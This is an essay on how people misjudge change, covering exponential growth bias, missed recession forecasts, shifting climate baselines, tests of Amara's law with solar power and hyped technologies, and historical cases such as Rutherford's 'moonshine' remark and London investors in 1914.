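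When something grows exponentially, a straight-line forecast is only a little off at first but far too low later. Suppose a town has 1,000 cases of a disease and the number doubles every three days. After three days there are 2,000 cases, and someone who thinks in straight lines expects another 1,000 every three days. On day six they expect 3,000 and the true figure is 4,000, a difference that anyone could put down to bad data. On day thirty they expect 11,000, but cases have doubled ten times to 1,024,000, which is 93 times the forecast. Thinking in straight lines also makes precautions look less effective than they are. If the town slows the spread so that cases double every six days, it has 32,000 cases after a month instead of about a million.

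Knowing about the bias did not protect people from it. In one of the experiments in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, between 83 and 91 percent of participants, depending on the wording, expected other people to underestimate the number of cases, but then underestimated it themselves. People did better when they were given doubling times instead of daily growth rates. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* describes work by Lammers and colleagues, who took some participants through the calculation in small steps. Those participants made smaller errors and were more willing to support social distancing. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that people don't do the arithmetic, not that they are unwilling to face the answer.

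Real growth does not go on forever, though, and *Intuition and exponential growth* notes that exponential models describe such processes only for some periods. After 69 days of doubling, the imaginary town would have more cases than there are people on Earth. Someone who expects growth to slow too early will be badly wrong about next month but may be closer to the truth about next year than someone who trusts the formula. Exponential growth bias leads people to underestimate growth while it lasts, which is one reason people give for the second half of Amara's law, that we underestimate technology in the long run.

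### Economists and recessions

If people generally expect too little change, one might hope that professional economic forecasters would have learned not to, since they revise their forecasts every month and find out within two years whether they were right.

Loungani's *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts* (2000) examined forecasts of economic growth made between 1989 and 1998 and collected by the firm Consensus Economics. In *The Arcane Art of Predicting Recessions* (2000), he reported that forecasters had predicted only two of the 60 recessions of the 1990s a year ahead, and still missed two-thirds of them seven months ahead.

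*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) extended the work to 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It counted a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases. The table shows how the average private forecast did as the year approached. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, counts the cases in which the forecast was right about whether there would be a recession.

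| When economists made the forecast | Recessions missed, of 153 | False alarms, of 1,153 normal years | Right, of 1,306 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 8 | 1,150 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 18 | 1,149 |
| April of the year itself | 69 | 27 | 1,210 |
| October of the year itself | 35 | 33 | 1,238 |

All five early successes came in 2008 or later. Before that, forecasters had missed all 70 recessions. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), where Loungani worked, did no better, missing 147 of the 153 recessions at the earliest date. Using a longer list of countries, the analyst Andrew Brigden found that the IMF had projected fewer than a quarter of downturns even by the spring of the year they occurred (BNN Bloomberg, 2019).

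The method produces part of this failure. An and colleagues selected years in which output fell and asked whether the forecasts for those years had been too high. Anyone with imperfect knowledge will look too optimistic in years chosen because they went badly. By the same logic, forecasters should look too pessimistic in boom years, and the economists found that they did. In December of a boom year, forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points below actual growth. Forecasts stayed close to the normal rate of growth in both cases, so the forecasters were not simply optimistic. A sensible person's forecasts would do the same if the data gave little early warning.

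Other results count against the forecasters. Across all years, good and bad, their forecasts started too high and drifted down, whereas errors caused only by a lack of information would have cancelled out. They also revised their forecasts too slowly. If they had used all the available news, nobody could have predicted their next revision from their last. Yet for every percentage point they cut from a forecast over the winter, they typically cut another third of a point by the following October. In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus gave a psychological explanation for such smoothness, that we break the news to ourselves gradually. In recession years, however, this pattern almost disappeared. By the October before a recession, forecasters had already lowered their figure in 134 of the 153 cases, but they had lowered it below zero in only 14. They had seen that the economy was weakening but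 underestimated how much.

Incentives may matter as well as psychology. Loungani quotes the forecaster Gary Shilling as saying that "whistle-blowers are unemployable". Economists lose customers if they wrongly predict a slump, but keep them if they miss one along with everyone else. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the IMF has no customers of that kind and its forecasts were nearly identical to those of private forecasters. Loungani suggests that the two groups copy each other and that both rely on governments' own figures.

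A growth forecast given as a single number cannot show a three-in-ten chance of a slump. An economist who believed in such a chance might still correctly publish a forecast of 1 percent growth, and if the slump came, the table would record a miss. This is Ellenberg's objection applied to economies. One remedy is to estimate the risk directly. OECD Ecoscope's *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds to assess recession risks in OECD countries* (2025) presents Doombot, an algorithm that does this for each country. It tries a very large number of combinations of economic indicators, keeps the equations that fit well and make economic sense, and averages their results. The averaging improves its predictions on data not used to fit the equations.

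### Shifting baselines

People usually judge what is normal from their own memory. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that this had misled his field, because each generation of scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of its own career as the natural state and measured losses from there. A large decline could therefore look like a series of small ones. Pauly called this shifting baseline syndrome.

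Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, found that people's sense of what temperatures are normal can shift in much less than a generation. They took 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, written between March 2014 and November 2016, and used a list of words to identify those about the weather. For each county and week, they compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for that place and time of year. They then examined how the number of posts about the weather depended on how unusual the temperature was and on how often the county had already had such temperatures over the previous fifteen years.

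People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season. Where unusual cold returned year after year, the extra posts dwindled and disappeared after about five years. This pattern implies that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years ago, and give the most weight to the period two to four years ago. Unusual heat in humid places seemed to become unremarkable even sooner, though that estimate is rougher because the researchers had less data.

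People stopped remarking on uncomfortable temperatures but still suffered from them. To test whether people no longer minded the cold, perhaps because they had bought better coats, the researchers measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Uncomfortable temperatures still made these posts gloomier after five to ten years of repetition. The researchers compare this to the fable of the frog that stays in slowly heating water.

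A moving baseline hides a steady trend almost completely. Suppose a place warms by 0.05°C every year and its people compare each year with the weather of about four years before. Every year then seems 0.2°C too warm, even year 80, when the place has warmed by 4°C. Moore and colleagues ran a fuller version of this calculation on 40 climate simulations of a high-emissions future. Warming over the century was very large relative to 1981–2010, but it hovered just above zero relative to the baseline that people seem to use. By that baseline, the weather would have seemed cooler than normal in 26 percent of years.

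Climate Central's *How was this winter's cold perceived* (2019) applied the same baseline to the winter of 2018–19. In 159 of 239 American locations, people would have perceived more cold weeks than the longer record justified. The organisation calculated those perceptions from the Twitter result instead of surveying people, so the figure illustrates the theory but does not test it.

Posting about the weather is also a loose measure of what people believe. Someone may stop posting about mild winters because they are no longer news, yet remain sure that the climate has changed. In a brief check, the researchers found that belief in climate change across counties did follow temperatures relative to the recent baseline, even after they allowed for total warming since the 1980s, though they call this an initial result. They also warn that people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods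 and wildfires than to a warm week.

It is uncertain how far the finding applies beyond weather, because few other things recur as regularly as the seasons. But the arithmetic applies to anything that people judge by recent experience. If a technology improves by 40 percent a year, it will always seem nearly four times better than it was four years earlier. A user who has lived with that pace for a decade will find it ordinary, even if their grandparents would have found it extraordinary. The user can still notice when the pace changes.

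### When "no change" is the best forecast

The table of recession forecasts gives a good reason to expect the usual. An economist who never predicted a recession would have been right in all 1,153 normal years and wrong in the 153 recessions. That beats the actual forecasts at both of the earlier dates, though only by three or four cases. The experts did better only once the year in question had begun. Similarly, in 1983 the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff found that the leading models of exchange rates predicted them no better than the assumption that next month's rate would equal today's.

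Expecting things to go on as they are is often the best simple way to forecast, but whether it works depends on what the forecaster holds constant. In the imaginary epidemic, someone who expected the number of cases to stay the same would have been badly wrong, while someone who expected the doubling time to stay the same would have done very well for a month. A forecaster in England who predicted every decade that output would grow about as fast as it had in the decade before would have been roughly right for centuries. He would have gone wrong when growth sped up during the Industrial Revolution, then been roughly right again once the faster rate settled in. Such forecasts fail when the rate of change itself changes. Smith, Malthus and Ricardo made their mistakes at such a point, and for good reasons.

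A status-quo forecast's long record of accuracy is little evidence of how it will do at a turning point. Separately, people in laboratory experiments are sometimes too slow and sometimes too quick to notice that the rate has changed.

People also tend to give too much weight to a lack of warnings from experts. In the April before a recession, forecasters predicted it in 5 of 153 cases, and they also predicted a recession in 8 of the 1,153 normal years. A prediction was therefore useful evidence, with a Bayes factor of about 4.7. The absence of a prediction had a Bayes factor of about 0.97, which lowered the chance of a recession only from 11.7 percent to 11.4.

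The most likely outcome can be far from certain. If Karnofsky's prior of one in fifty were updated on evidence with a Bayes factor of 40, the chance of a transition this century would be about 45 percent. "No transition" would still be the best single guess, but someone who planned only for an ordinary century would be ignoring nearly half the probability.

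## Is Amara's law true?

Someone who forecasts exponential growth with a straight line will eventually guess far too low. Amara's law adds an earlier error in the other direction. In the usual wording, people "tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run" and underestimate it in the long run. If that is right, the same people should raise false alarms about a technology's next few years and miss changes it brings over the next few decades.

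### Who said it

Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* dates the usual wording to 1978, but it is unclear where he first said it. In *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, the science writer Matt Ridley quotes the forecaster Paul Saffo, who began working for Amara in 1984. Saffo says that Amara had the idea long before then, and he expects the first instance to be in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. Other people named the law after Amara, which always made him a little uncomfortable.

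The idea is older than its name. In *Libraries of the Future* (1965), the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider cited "a modern maxim" that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. Saffo has seen vaguer versions from the early 1900s, and he credits Amara with stating the idea crisply and applying it to business forecasting.

Many people credit Bill Gates instead. The quotations site WIST (2023) finds his version, which contrasts two years with ten, in the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, three decades after Licklider's. Farnam Street's *Gates' Law* also mentions attributions to the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, the motivational speaker Tony Robbins and the management writer Peter Drucker. Clarke is an odd candidate because he disagreed with the half about overestimating change in the short run. Econ Analysis Tools' *Arthur C. Clarke and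 future technology* (2024) quotes a 1951 passage in which he wrote that the most daring prophecies "seem laughably conservative" in the long run, "and often in the short one".

### A straight line and an S-curve

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills. Suppose a device follows such a curve and reaches half of all households fifteen years after launch. The percentage of households that own it after t years is 100/(1 + e<sup>−0.4(t − 15)</sup>). The public expects it to gain three percentage points every year. The last column of the table shows a less useful device with the same timing, which only a fifth of households ever want.

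| Years after launch | Expected share | Share of the successful device | Share of the less useful device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 30% | 12% | 2% |
| 15 | 45% | 50% | 10% |
| 20 | 60% | 88% | 18% |
| 25 | 75% | 98% | 20% |

For the successful device, the expectation is too high until a little after year 14 and then too low, as Amara said. But this depends on how much people expect. If they expect one point a year, the switch comes soon after year 9. If they expect seven points a year, they are too optimistic until every household has one. For the less useful device, an expectation of three points a year is always too high. An S-curve produces Amara's law only when the technology succeeds and people's hopes for it are moderate.

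Forecasters who extrapolate from a spurt can overestimate long-run progress, the reverse of what Amara's law predicts. *Avoiding S-curve error* (Seth's Blog, 2014) gives an example from a chart of dynamic range, the span between the weakest and strongest signals a device can handle. A line through the values for 1885 and 1925 gives a far too low estimate for the present day, while a line through the values for 1928 and 1933 gives one that is far too high.

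### Why the effects take time

A new technology usually does little until people have invested in other things that make it useful. Ridley notes that inventors had perfected light bulbs, dynamos and electric motors by 1885, but that electricity began to transform factories only in the early decades of the twentieth century. The economic historian Paul David made this the standard example in 1990. A factory owner who replaced his steam engine with one large motor but kept the old shafts and belts gained little. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work. That required new buildings and new habits, and few owners would scrap a working factory to make the change.

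In his 2026 Digitopoly column *Amara's Law*, the economist Shane Greenstein calls such obstacles frictions. An office that wants new software has to deal with purchasing rules, compatibility checks, training, and departments with their own budgets. His best example is digital music. The MP3 format made songs small enough to send over the internet, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted them. But there were no suitable licences or good ways to pay, and for years the industry saw mainly lawsuits and falling revenue. Subscription streaming emerged over the following two decades.

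Greenstein argues that both halves of the law have the same cause. Technologists focus on the technology and forget the economy around it, so they leave out the frictions that will slow it down and what thousands of firms will build on it once those frictions are gone. This is a plausible account of music and electricity, but some technologies never overcame their frictions.

### Solar power

Solar power is the best-documented case of experts expecting too little. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected 244 GW by 2030. According to The Economist's *What makes solar energy revolutionary is the rate of growth* (2024), the world reached that level in 2016. Greenpeace had projected 921 GW by 2030, but capacity was already 1,419 GW in 2023. PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed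 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026) puts the total at the end of 2025 at about 2,800 GW. The IEA's projection implied growth of about 12 percent a year, while actual growth from 2009 to 2025 was about 35 percent a year.

In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey examined how the agency got its figures. The agency's main scenario assumed that the world would keep installing the same number of gigawatts every year. Each new edition started from the latest, higher figure and held it flat again. This was a status-quo expectation that held the yearly amount constant when it should have held the growth rate constant.

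Koomey points out that flat annual installations don't fit with falling prices. The cost of solar panels has fallen by 20 to 25 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. If the world has 500 GW of solar and adds 100 GW a year, the total doubles in five years and again in the next ten, which should make panels 36 to 44 percent cheaper. Yet in the scenario, annual installations don't rise in response to the lower price.

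The agency rejects the criticism. In answers published with the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020), it says that its scenarios show where existing and announced policies would lead and are not forecasts, and that governments later adopted stronger policies, above all China after 2007. This defense has some merit, since China installed more than half of the world's new solar capacity in 2025. But Koomey asks why keeping the same policies would stop the growth if policy had produced it.

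Published forecasts of solar installations were also too low. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to peak at 120 to 125 GW through 2024. Canary Media's *Chart* (2024) gives the IEA's own forecast for 2024, made at the start of that year, which was about 200 GW too low. The table's 2024 outcome comes from REN21's *Renewables 2025 Global Status Report* (2025).

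| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast as a share of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, early 2024 | About 390 GW added in 2024 | 602 GW | 65% |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | At most 125 GW added in 2024 | 602 GW | 21% |
| Greenpeace, 2009 | 921 GW in total by 2030 | 2,800 GW by 2025 | 33% at most |
| IEA, 2009 | 244 GW in total by 2030 | 2,800 GW by 2025 | 9% at most |

This case fits only the long-run half of Amara's law. Under the law, the IEA's forecast for the coming year should have been too high, but it was a third too low. Its forecast for two decades ahead was also too low, by much more, as exponential growth bias would lead one to expect. A defender of the law could reply that solar cells date from the 1950s, so their short run ended long before 2009.

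Forecasters have kept underestimating solar power despite long experience. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer, who favour a fully renewable energy system, report in pv magazine that every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 projected too little solar, though the projections of total energy demand, which changes slowly, were largely accurate. Even the 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 had yearly solar installations peaking at 657 GW in 2040, and the world installed more than 600 GW in 2025. Economists who model climate policy may also be too pessimistic about solar costs. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) found that 85 percent of the solar costs in their scenarios were above its own median forecast, though for wind the two agreed well.

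But people who trusted the trend were wrong too. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) extended solar's thirty-year trend of 42.5 percent annual growth and calculated that solar would supply 20 percent of the world's primary energy in 2027. The paper offered this only to illustrate what past growth would imply, and the figure was far too high. Growth since 2012 has averaged about 29 percent a year, and solar still supplies only a few percent of primary energy.

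The flat forecasts may soon prove correct. Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, reports the agency's latest forecast, which averages about 600 GW a year from 2026 to 2031, roughly the 2025 level. Rathi (2026), in *The world crossed a major solar milestone. No one noticed*, gives a forecast by the research firm BloombergNEF that implies a similar pace over the next decade. He also notes that places with a lot of solar, such as California and Australia, already have negative electricity prices around midday, so more panels are of little use there without batteries. The consultancy GlobalData, in Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026), expects the first decline in annual additions since 2018, followed by a recovery from 2027. If solar has reached the upper bend of its growth curve, anyone who extends the trend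 of the past fifteen years will overestimate its long-run growth.

### Technologies that stayed disappointing

Forecasters expected too much of some technologies, which still fall short in the long run. In *What's Behind Technological Hype*, the business scholar Jeffrey Funk (2019) recalls that in 2001 the US National Science Foundation forecast a nanotechnology market of $1 trillion by 2015. In 2019 the market for graphene and carbon nanotubes, the most hyped nanotechnologies, was far less than $5 billion and barely growing. The true shortfall was smaller than those figures imply, because the 2019 figure covers only two materials, but there is no sign of a late surge in them. By then the US government had spent more than $30 billion on nuclear fusion, which had not generated any electricity. Funk also lists hydrogen vehicles, cellulosic ethanol and solar water heaters among the causes that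 environmentalists took up and later forgot.

But Funk did not reliably predict which technologies would succeed. In the same article, he listed solar cells and electric cars among the technologies people had expected too much of for decades. The world has since installed more than two terawatts of solar capacity, so someone who doubted every new technology would have been right about nanotubes but wrong about solar cells.

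The IEA has faced the opposite complaint about carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from power stations and factories. Its 2020 answers address whether its scenarios rely too much on the technology, which "hasn't lived up to past hopes". Because one organisation has made errors in both directions, the type of technology seems to matter at least as much as the length of the forecast.

### Which run is the long run?

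Amara's wording gives no dates, so no disappointment can count against the law's claim about the long run. A defender of the law can always say, for example, that fusion's long run has not arrived yet.

The versions that do specify a length of time contradict each other. Licklider put the long run at five or ten years and Gates at ten. Ridley thinks people expect too much of an innovation in its first ten years, too little in its first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. So a ten-year forecast that proves too high is evidence against Gates's version and in favour of Ridley's. Someone who chooses a version after seeing the result can always find one that fits.

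Ridley's version is at least testable. After the AI program AlphaGo had beaten the world's best Go players, he applied it to self-driving cars. He expected many published complaints ten years later that the cars had failed to arrive, and he expected those complaints to look foolish ten years after that.

### Choosing only the winners

Ridley's historical cases are steam locomotives, electricity, the internet and the human genome. The first three transformed the world, and he thinks genomics is on its way to doing the same. Choosing technologies that succeeded or seem likely to favors Amara's law, because people can't have underestimated the long-run effects of a technology that came to nothing.

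Suppose that experts expect each of 100 new technologies to reach half of all homes within twenty years. In that time, twenty of them reach 90 percent of homes and the other eighty reach 5 percent. The average is 22 percent, so the experts' forecast was more than twice too high. But a historian who studies only the technologies that readers have heard of will see just the twenty successes and conclude that the experts underestimated every one. Judging economists only on their forecasts for recession years makes them look too optimistic in much the same way.

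Ridley also quotes striking predictions by individuals, which do not show what most people expected. To show early enthusiasm for steam, he cites 1791 verses in which the physician and poet Erasmus Darwin foresaw steam-driven barges, cars and "flying-chariot[s]". To show later doubt about the internet, he cites the economist Paul Krugman, who wrote in 1998 that it would be clear by about 2005 that the internet's economic impact had been no greater than the fax machine's.

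Researchers can avoid this problem by starting from lists drawn up in advance. The magazine *MIT Technology Review* has named ten breakthrough technologies a year for 25 years, and MIT DUSP's *Flipping Flops* notes that some changed the world while others failed.

### Scoring old forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright scored the list in 2002 and found that fewer than half had arrived in time, although the forecasts for computers and communications were about 80 percent correct.

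Holden Karnofsky commissioned another check for his blog, Cold Takes. He wanted people who had thought seriously about the future but had not become famous for being right about it, so the firm Arb Research examined predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Among the predictions Arb could judge right or wrong, Asimov and Clarke each got a little under half right, and Heinlein got about a third right.

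The accuracy of Clarke's predictions seems to have depended on how far ahead he was looking. Observational Epidemiology's *Remembering the future* (2017) judges him remarkably prescient over 25 or 30 years, but calls his record beyond that "simply bad". In 1962 he published a timetable that had people colonising other planets by about 2000. Yet Observational Epidemiology's *Arthur C Clarke and the futurist's inflection point* (2018) quotes him warning, around 1964, that any reasonable-sounding prediction would look ridiculously conservative within fifty years.

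These hit rates don't support the long-run half of the law. Kahn and Wiener forecast up to 33 years ahead, and their typical error was to expect something that did not come. But scoring a list of predictions favours that result, because a prediction that something will exist by a certain date can fail only by being too bold, and an innovation that nobody listed cannot count as a miss. Hit rates also don't measure how much an innovation mattered once it arrived. A forecaster could correctly predict home computers for 2000 without foreseeing their effect on shops and newspapers.

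### Can one person make both errors?

As worded, Amara's law describes what people think at one moment about the short run and the long run, but Ridley's history compares what people thought at different times. In his telling, Darwin was excited about steam in 1791, and by 1814 most people had dismissed the steam locomotive. These may have been different people. If enthusiasts speak first and cynics later, the result would look like Amara's law even when no individual held both mistaken views.

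To test Amara's law properly, researchers would have to ask the same people, on the same day, how far a technology will have spread in three years and in thirty, and later compare both answers with what happened. The IEA has come closest to this with its one-year and twenty-year forecasts for solar, and both were too low.

The law's most useful lesson for judging an era is that a forecast of upheaval can be wrong about the date but right about the upheaval. An invention that doesn't remake the world within a year may still change how our grandchildren live, and the early disappointment is only weak evidence that it won't. After ten years, both devices in the table above have fallen well short of the 30 percent that people expected, although one will end up in nearly every home and the other in one home in five. Falling short therefore has a Bayes factor of 1 between the two and doesn't help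 tell them apart. An observer would have to look at how many homes actually have the device, and why the others don't.

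## Did contemporaries miss the great turning points?

Later writers have accused many people of missing a turning point, including Wrigley's Englishman of the 1790s, who knew about the French Revolution but not the Industrial Revolution. A person can fail to notice a great change, notice it but underrate its scale, or expect it but get the date wrong. Most of the famous examples are mistakes about scale or date, and in a few the accused person made no mistake.

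### The classical economists

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, who lived through the start of the Industrial Revolution, come closest to having missed a turning point entirely. Big Sky Ideas' *Classical economists did not notice the leap while it was happening* (2012) quotes Wrigley's judgement that they were "not merely unconscious" of the changes around them but committed to a theory of economic development that left no room for such changes. They did know about the machines, and Ricardo conceded in a chapter added to the 1821 edition of his *Principles of Political Economy* that machines could harm workers. But he did not foresee that output per person would keep rising for generations after the best farmland had run out.

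The economists had historical grounds for expecting growth to stop. Holland had become the richest country in Europe in the seventeenth century, and then its growth had slowed almost to nothing. In their defence, Wrigley argues that they accurately described earlier industrial advances, according to a review of his book in Times Higher Education, *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*. They went wrong because coal had removed the old limit on growth, since a mine could supply heat that would otherwise have required a vast area of woodland.

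Other people did notice how much manufacturing was changing. According to the Open University, a writer named Combe was already calling the changes in manufacturing across Great Britain a "revolution" before the wars with France began in 1793. In 1795 the physician John Aikin wrote that the "future progress" of the country's commerce was "beyond the reach of calculation". The poet Robert Southey wrote in 1812 that a tremendous change had been going on for forty years. Two years later Patrick Colquhoun, who had studied the cotton industry since the 1780s, was astonished by how fast manufacturing had grown.

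So fewer people missed the change than Wrigley's ordinary man suggests. These writers were looking at cotton mills and new towns, where the growth was obvious. The economists were asking whether growth could raise living standards permanently, which was harder to answer. In the 1810s there was little evidence that it could, because bread was expensive and many workers' wages had barely improved. Observers could see the change clearly but still had no reliable way to judge its scale.

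### Thomas Bell and natural selection

On July 1, 1858, the secretary of the Linnean Society of London read out papers by Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace on natural selection. The society's proceedings, reproduced by Darwin Online, show that its president, the dental surgeon and naturalist Thomas Bell, chaired the meeting. The following May, Bell said in his review of the year that it had not "been marked by any of those striking discoveries which at once revolutionize" a science. Exactly six months later, Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

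The Linnean Society's *160th anniversary of the presentation of "On the tendency of Species…"* (2018) takes Bell's remark at face value and concludes that he had no idea what was starting. The Wallace Fund's *Today is the 159th Anniversary of the reading of Darwin and Wallace's papers* (2017) reads it as a deliberate slight by an opponent of evolution. If so, Bell had noticed the papers and wanted others to forget them. Neither reading is based on direct evidence of what Bell was thinking.

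Bell also claimed less than people suppose. In the fuller version in Today in Science History's *Thomas Bell Quotes*, he first called the year productive in "contributions of interest and value", then said, correctly, only that no discovery had revolutionised a science "at once". *The famous Linnean Society meeting* (2022), an article in the society's own biological journal, goes further and argues that the papers promoted natural selection but largely left out the idea that new species would result, so Bell's much-maligned address may deserve a second look.

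Other naturalists did notice the papers. The botanist Joseph Hooker, who attended the meeting, recalled 28 years later that interest was intense but that the subject was too new and too ominous for opponents to argue against without preparation. Members had not received an agenda, so the papers took them by surprise. The young naturalist Alfred Newton stayed up late reading the printed version and thought it solved difficulties that had troubled him for months. Darwin later wrote that the papers had attracted very little attention, but he discussed many of the published comments in his letters from 1858 and 1859.

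The anatomist Richard Owen is a better example than Bell of a contemporary who underrated the idea, because he gave his opinion of it openly. In September 1858 he praised Wallace's account of how one variety replaces another, but said there was no reason to think it explained the origin of species. However, Darwin had not yet published most of his evidence, and Darwin himself concluded that a new view needs to be explained at considerable length.

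### Rutherford's moonshine

Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science in September 1933 that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine". Twelve years later an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima, and people have quoted his remark as an example of a bad prediction ever since.

Rutherford was responding to exaggerated hopes for atomic power. In 1932 his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. The newspaper *Reynolds's* announced that this might increase the electrical power available to humanity 160 times, according to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*. Each split nucleus did release about 17 million electronvolts, a unit of energy used for single particles. But Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, explain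 that only about one proton in 100 million hit its target. Even if each proton had carried only 20,000 electronvolts, the experimenters would have put in more than 100,000 times as much energy as they got out.

Newspapers shortened what Rutherford said. In the *Times* report, which Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reprints, he dismisses anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms. In New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, he was speaking only of what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal" and with present knowledge, and with that qualification he was right.

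Rutherford took the long-term possibility of atomic energy seriously. In 1916 he said he hoped nobody would learn to release the atom's energy until people had learned to live in peace, and Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* credits him with understanding better than anyone how much energy the atom held. Around 1930 he told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. In January 1936 he told an audience that the neutron, which his laboratory had discovered four years earlier, opened up new possibilities if someone could find a way to produce slow ones using little energy. The historian John Jenkin, whose argument Backreaction summarises, thinks Rutherford played down atomic energy on purpose, to delay a terrible weapon. His private comment about defence fits that theory, but his public remark about neutrons doesn't,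 because it pointed listeners in the direction that led to the bomb.

Leading scientists disagreed for four decades about whether people could harness atomic energy. Rutherford's former collaborator Frederick Soddy warned in 1903 that the earth was a storehouse of explosives awaiting a detonator. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would inevitably control atomic energy, perhaps soon and perhaps after a century. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane also expected success, but only after people had travelled to the moon. But Albert Einstein called the effort fruitless in 1934, and Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the goal seemed to recede as knowledge of nuclear reactions advanced. Vernadsky and Haldane correctly predicted the achievement and its scale, but neither could give a useful date.

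In late 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed by Rutherford's remark, thought of a chain reaction in which each neutron would release more neutrons. According to Nuclear Secrecy, the British patent office accepted his patent in 1936 but withheld it from publication at his request until 1949. A survey of opinions about atomic energy published in the 1930s would therefore miss the most accurate one.

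Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium nuclei could split in two, a process that physicists named fission. Badash and colleagues found that scientists recognised almost immediately that fission might finally release atomic energy, and that it was common knowledge that a bomb was now closer. But most nuclear physicists thought a weapon was so far off that the next generation would have to build it, when it actually took less than seven years.

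### The summer of 1914

Gavrilo Princip assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand of Austria-Hungary on June 28, 1914, and by August 4 all the major European powers except Italy were at war. In *Earning from History?* (2008), the historian Niall Ferguson examined whether investors in London had seen the war coming. They were well informed and had money at stake, so their trades should reveal their beliefs better than speeches would. The first mention he could find in the English-language press of possible financial harm from the crisis appeared 24 days after the assassination, on page 19 of *The Times* of July 22.

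When investors worry about a government's ability to pay, they sell its bonds, and the lower price means a higher yield for anyone who buys them. These are some of the weekly yields that Ferguson took from *The Economist*:

| Government bonds | June 26 | July 17 | July 24 | July 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33% | 3.29% | 3.33% | 3.55% |
| France | 3.59% | 3.62% | 3.69% | 3.64% |
| Germany | 3.90% | 3.92% | 3.95% | 4.11% |
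| Russia | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.24% |
| Austria | 4.71% | 4.94% | 5.00% | 5.13% |

Only the Austrian bond yield moved much before the last week of July 1914. Investors rushed to sell after Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on July 23. Shares in the mining company Rio Tinto fell 24 percent between July 20 and 30, according to *Saving the City* in the London Review of Books. By July 31 every major stock exchange had closed, and London's did not reopen until January.

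Investors underrated the chance of war, or at least its nearness, more than its scale. Ferguson (2005), in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market between the 1848 Revolution*, notes that before 1914 people widely expected a major European war to have drastic consequences for financial markets. Some predicted the damage fairly accurately but were so sure of it that they wrongly ruled out the war. The Polish banker Ivan Bloch argued in 1898 that a large war would end in "the bankruptcy of nations", and the journalist Norman Angell wrote in 1910 that financial interdependence had made war between great powers economically impossible.

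Ferguson argues that historians make the First World War look almost inevitable by tracing a chain of crises that ends in 1914. He thinks the war wasn't highly probable, because otherwise more people at the time would have seen it coming. This argument assumes that people at the time judged the risk well, so it can't show that they did. But his view has some support from the preceding decade. Crises over Morocco and the Balkans had barely moved the London bond market, and each had ended without a war among the great powers, so an investor who sold every time would have reacted to several false alarms.

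Calm bond prices are also weaker evidence of calm investors than they seem. By the end of 1914, British government bonds had lost 9.3 percent of their value. If investors in June had expected a war to cost them a tenth of their money, a rise in the probability of war from 1 percent to 11 percent would have cut the price by only 1 percent. The yield would have risen from 3.33 percent to about 3.36, less than it had moved in one ordinary week that June. Many investors could therefore have become much more worried without visibly moving prices. Ferguson (2006) also considered whether changes in the bond markets had made prices less sensitive to politics. He thought the growing separation of national markets explained part of the calm, but not why London was so slow to react in 1914.

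Twenty years later, investors reacted faster. They began selling German bonds in London almost as soon as Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bond prices began to fall in 1935. *The Economist* wrote in 1938 that nearly everyone in London's financial district had considered the possibility of war in recent weeks. Ferguson suggests that investors remember the lessons of a world war for about twenty-five years and then forget them, much as awareness of tsunamis faded in Japan.

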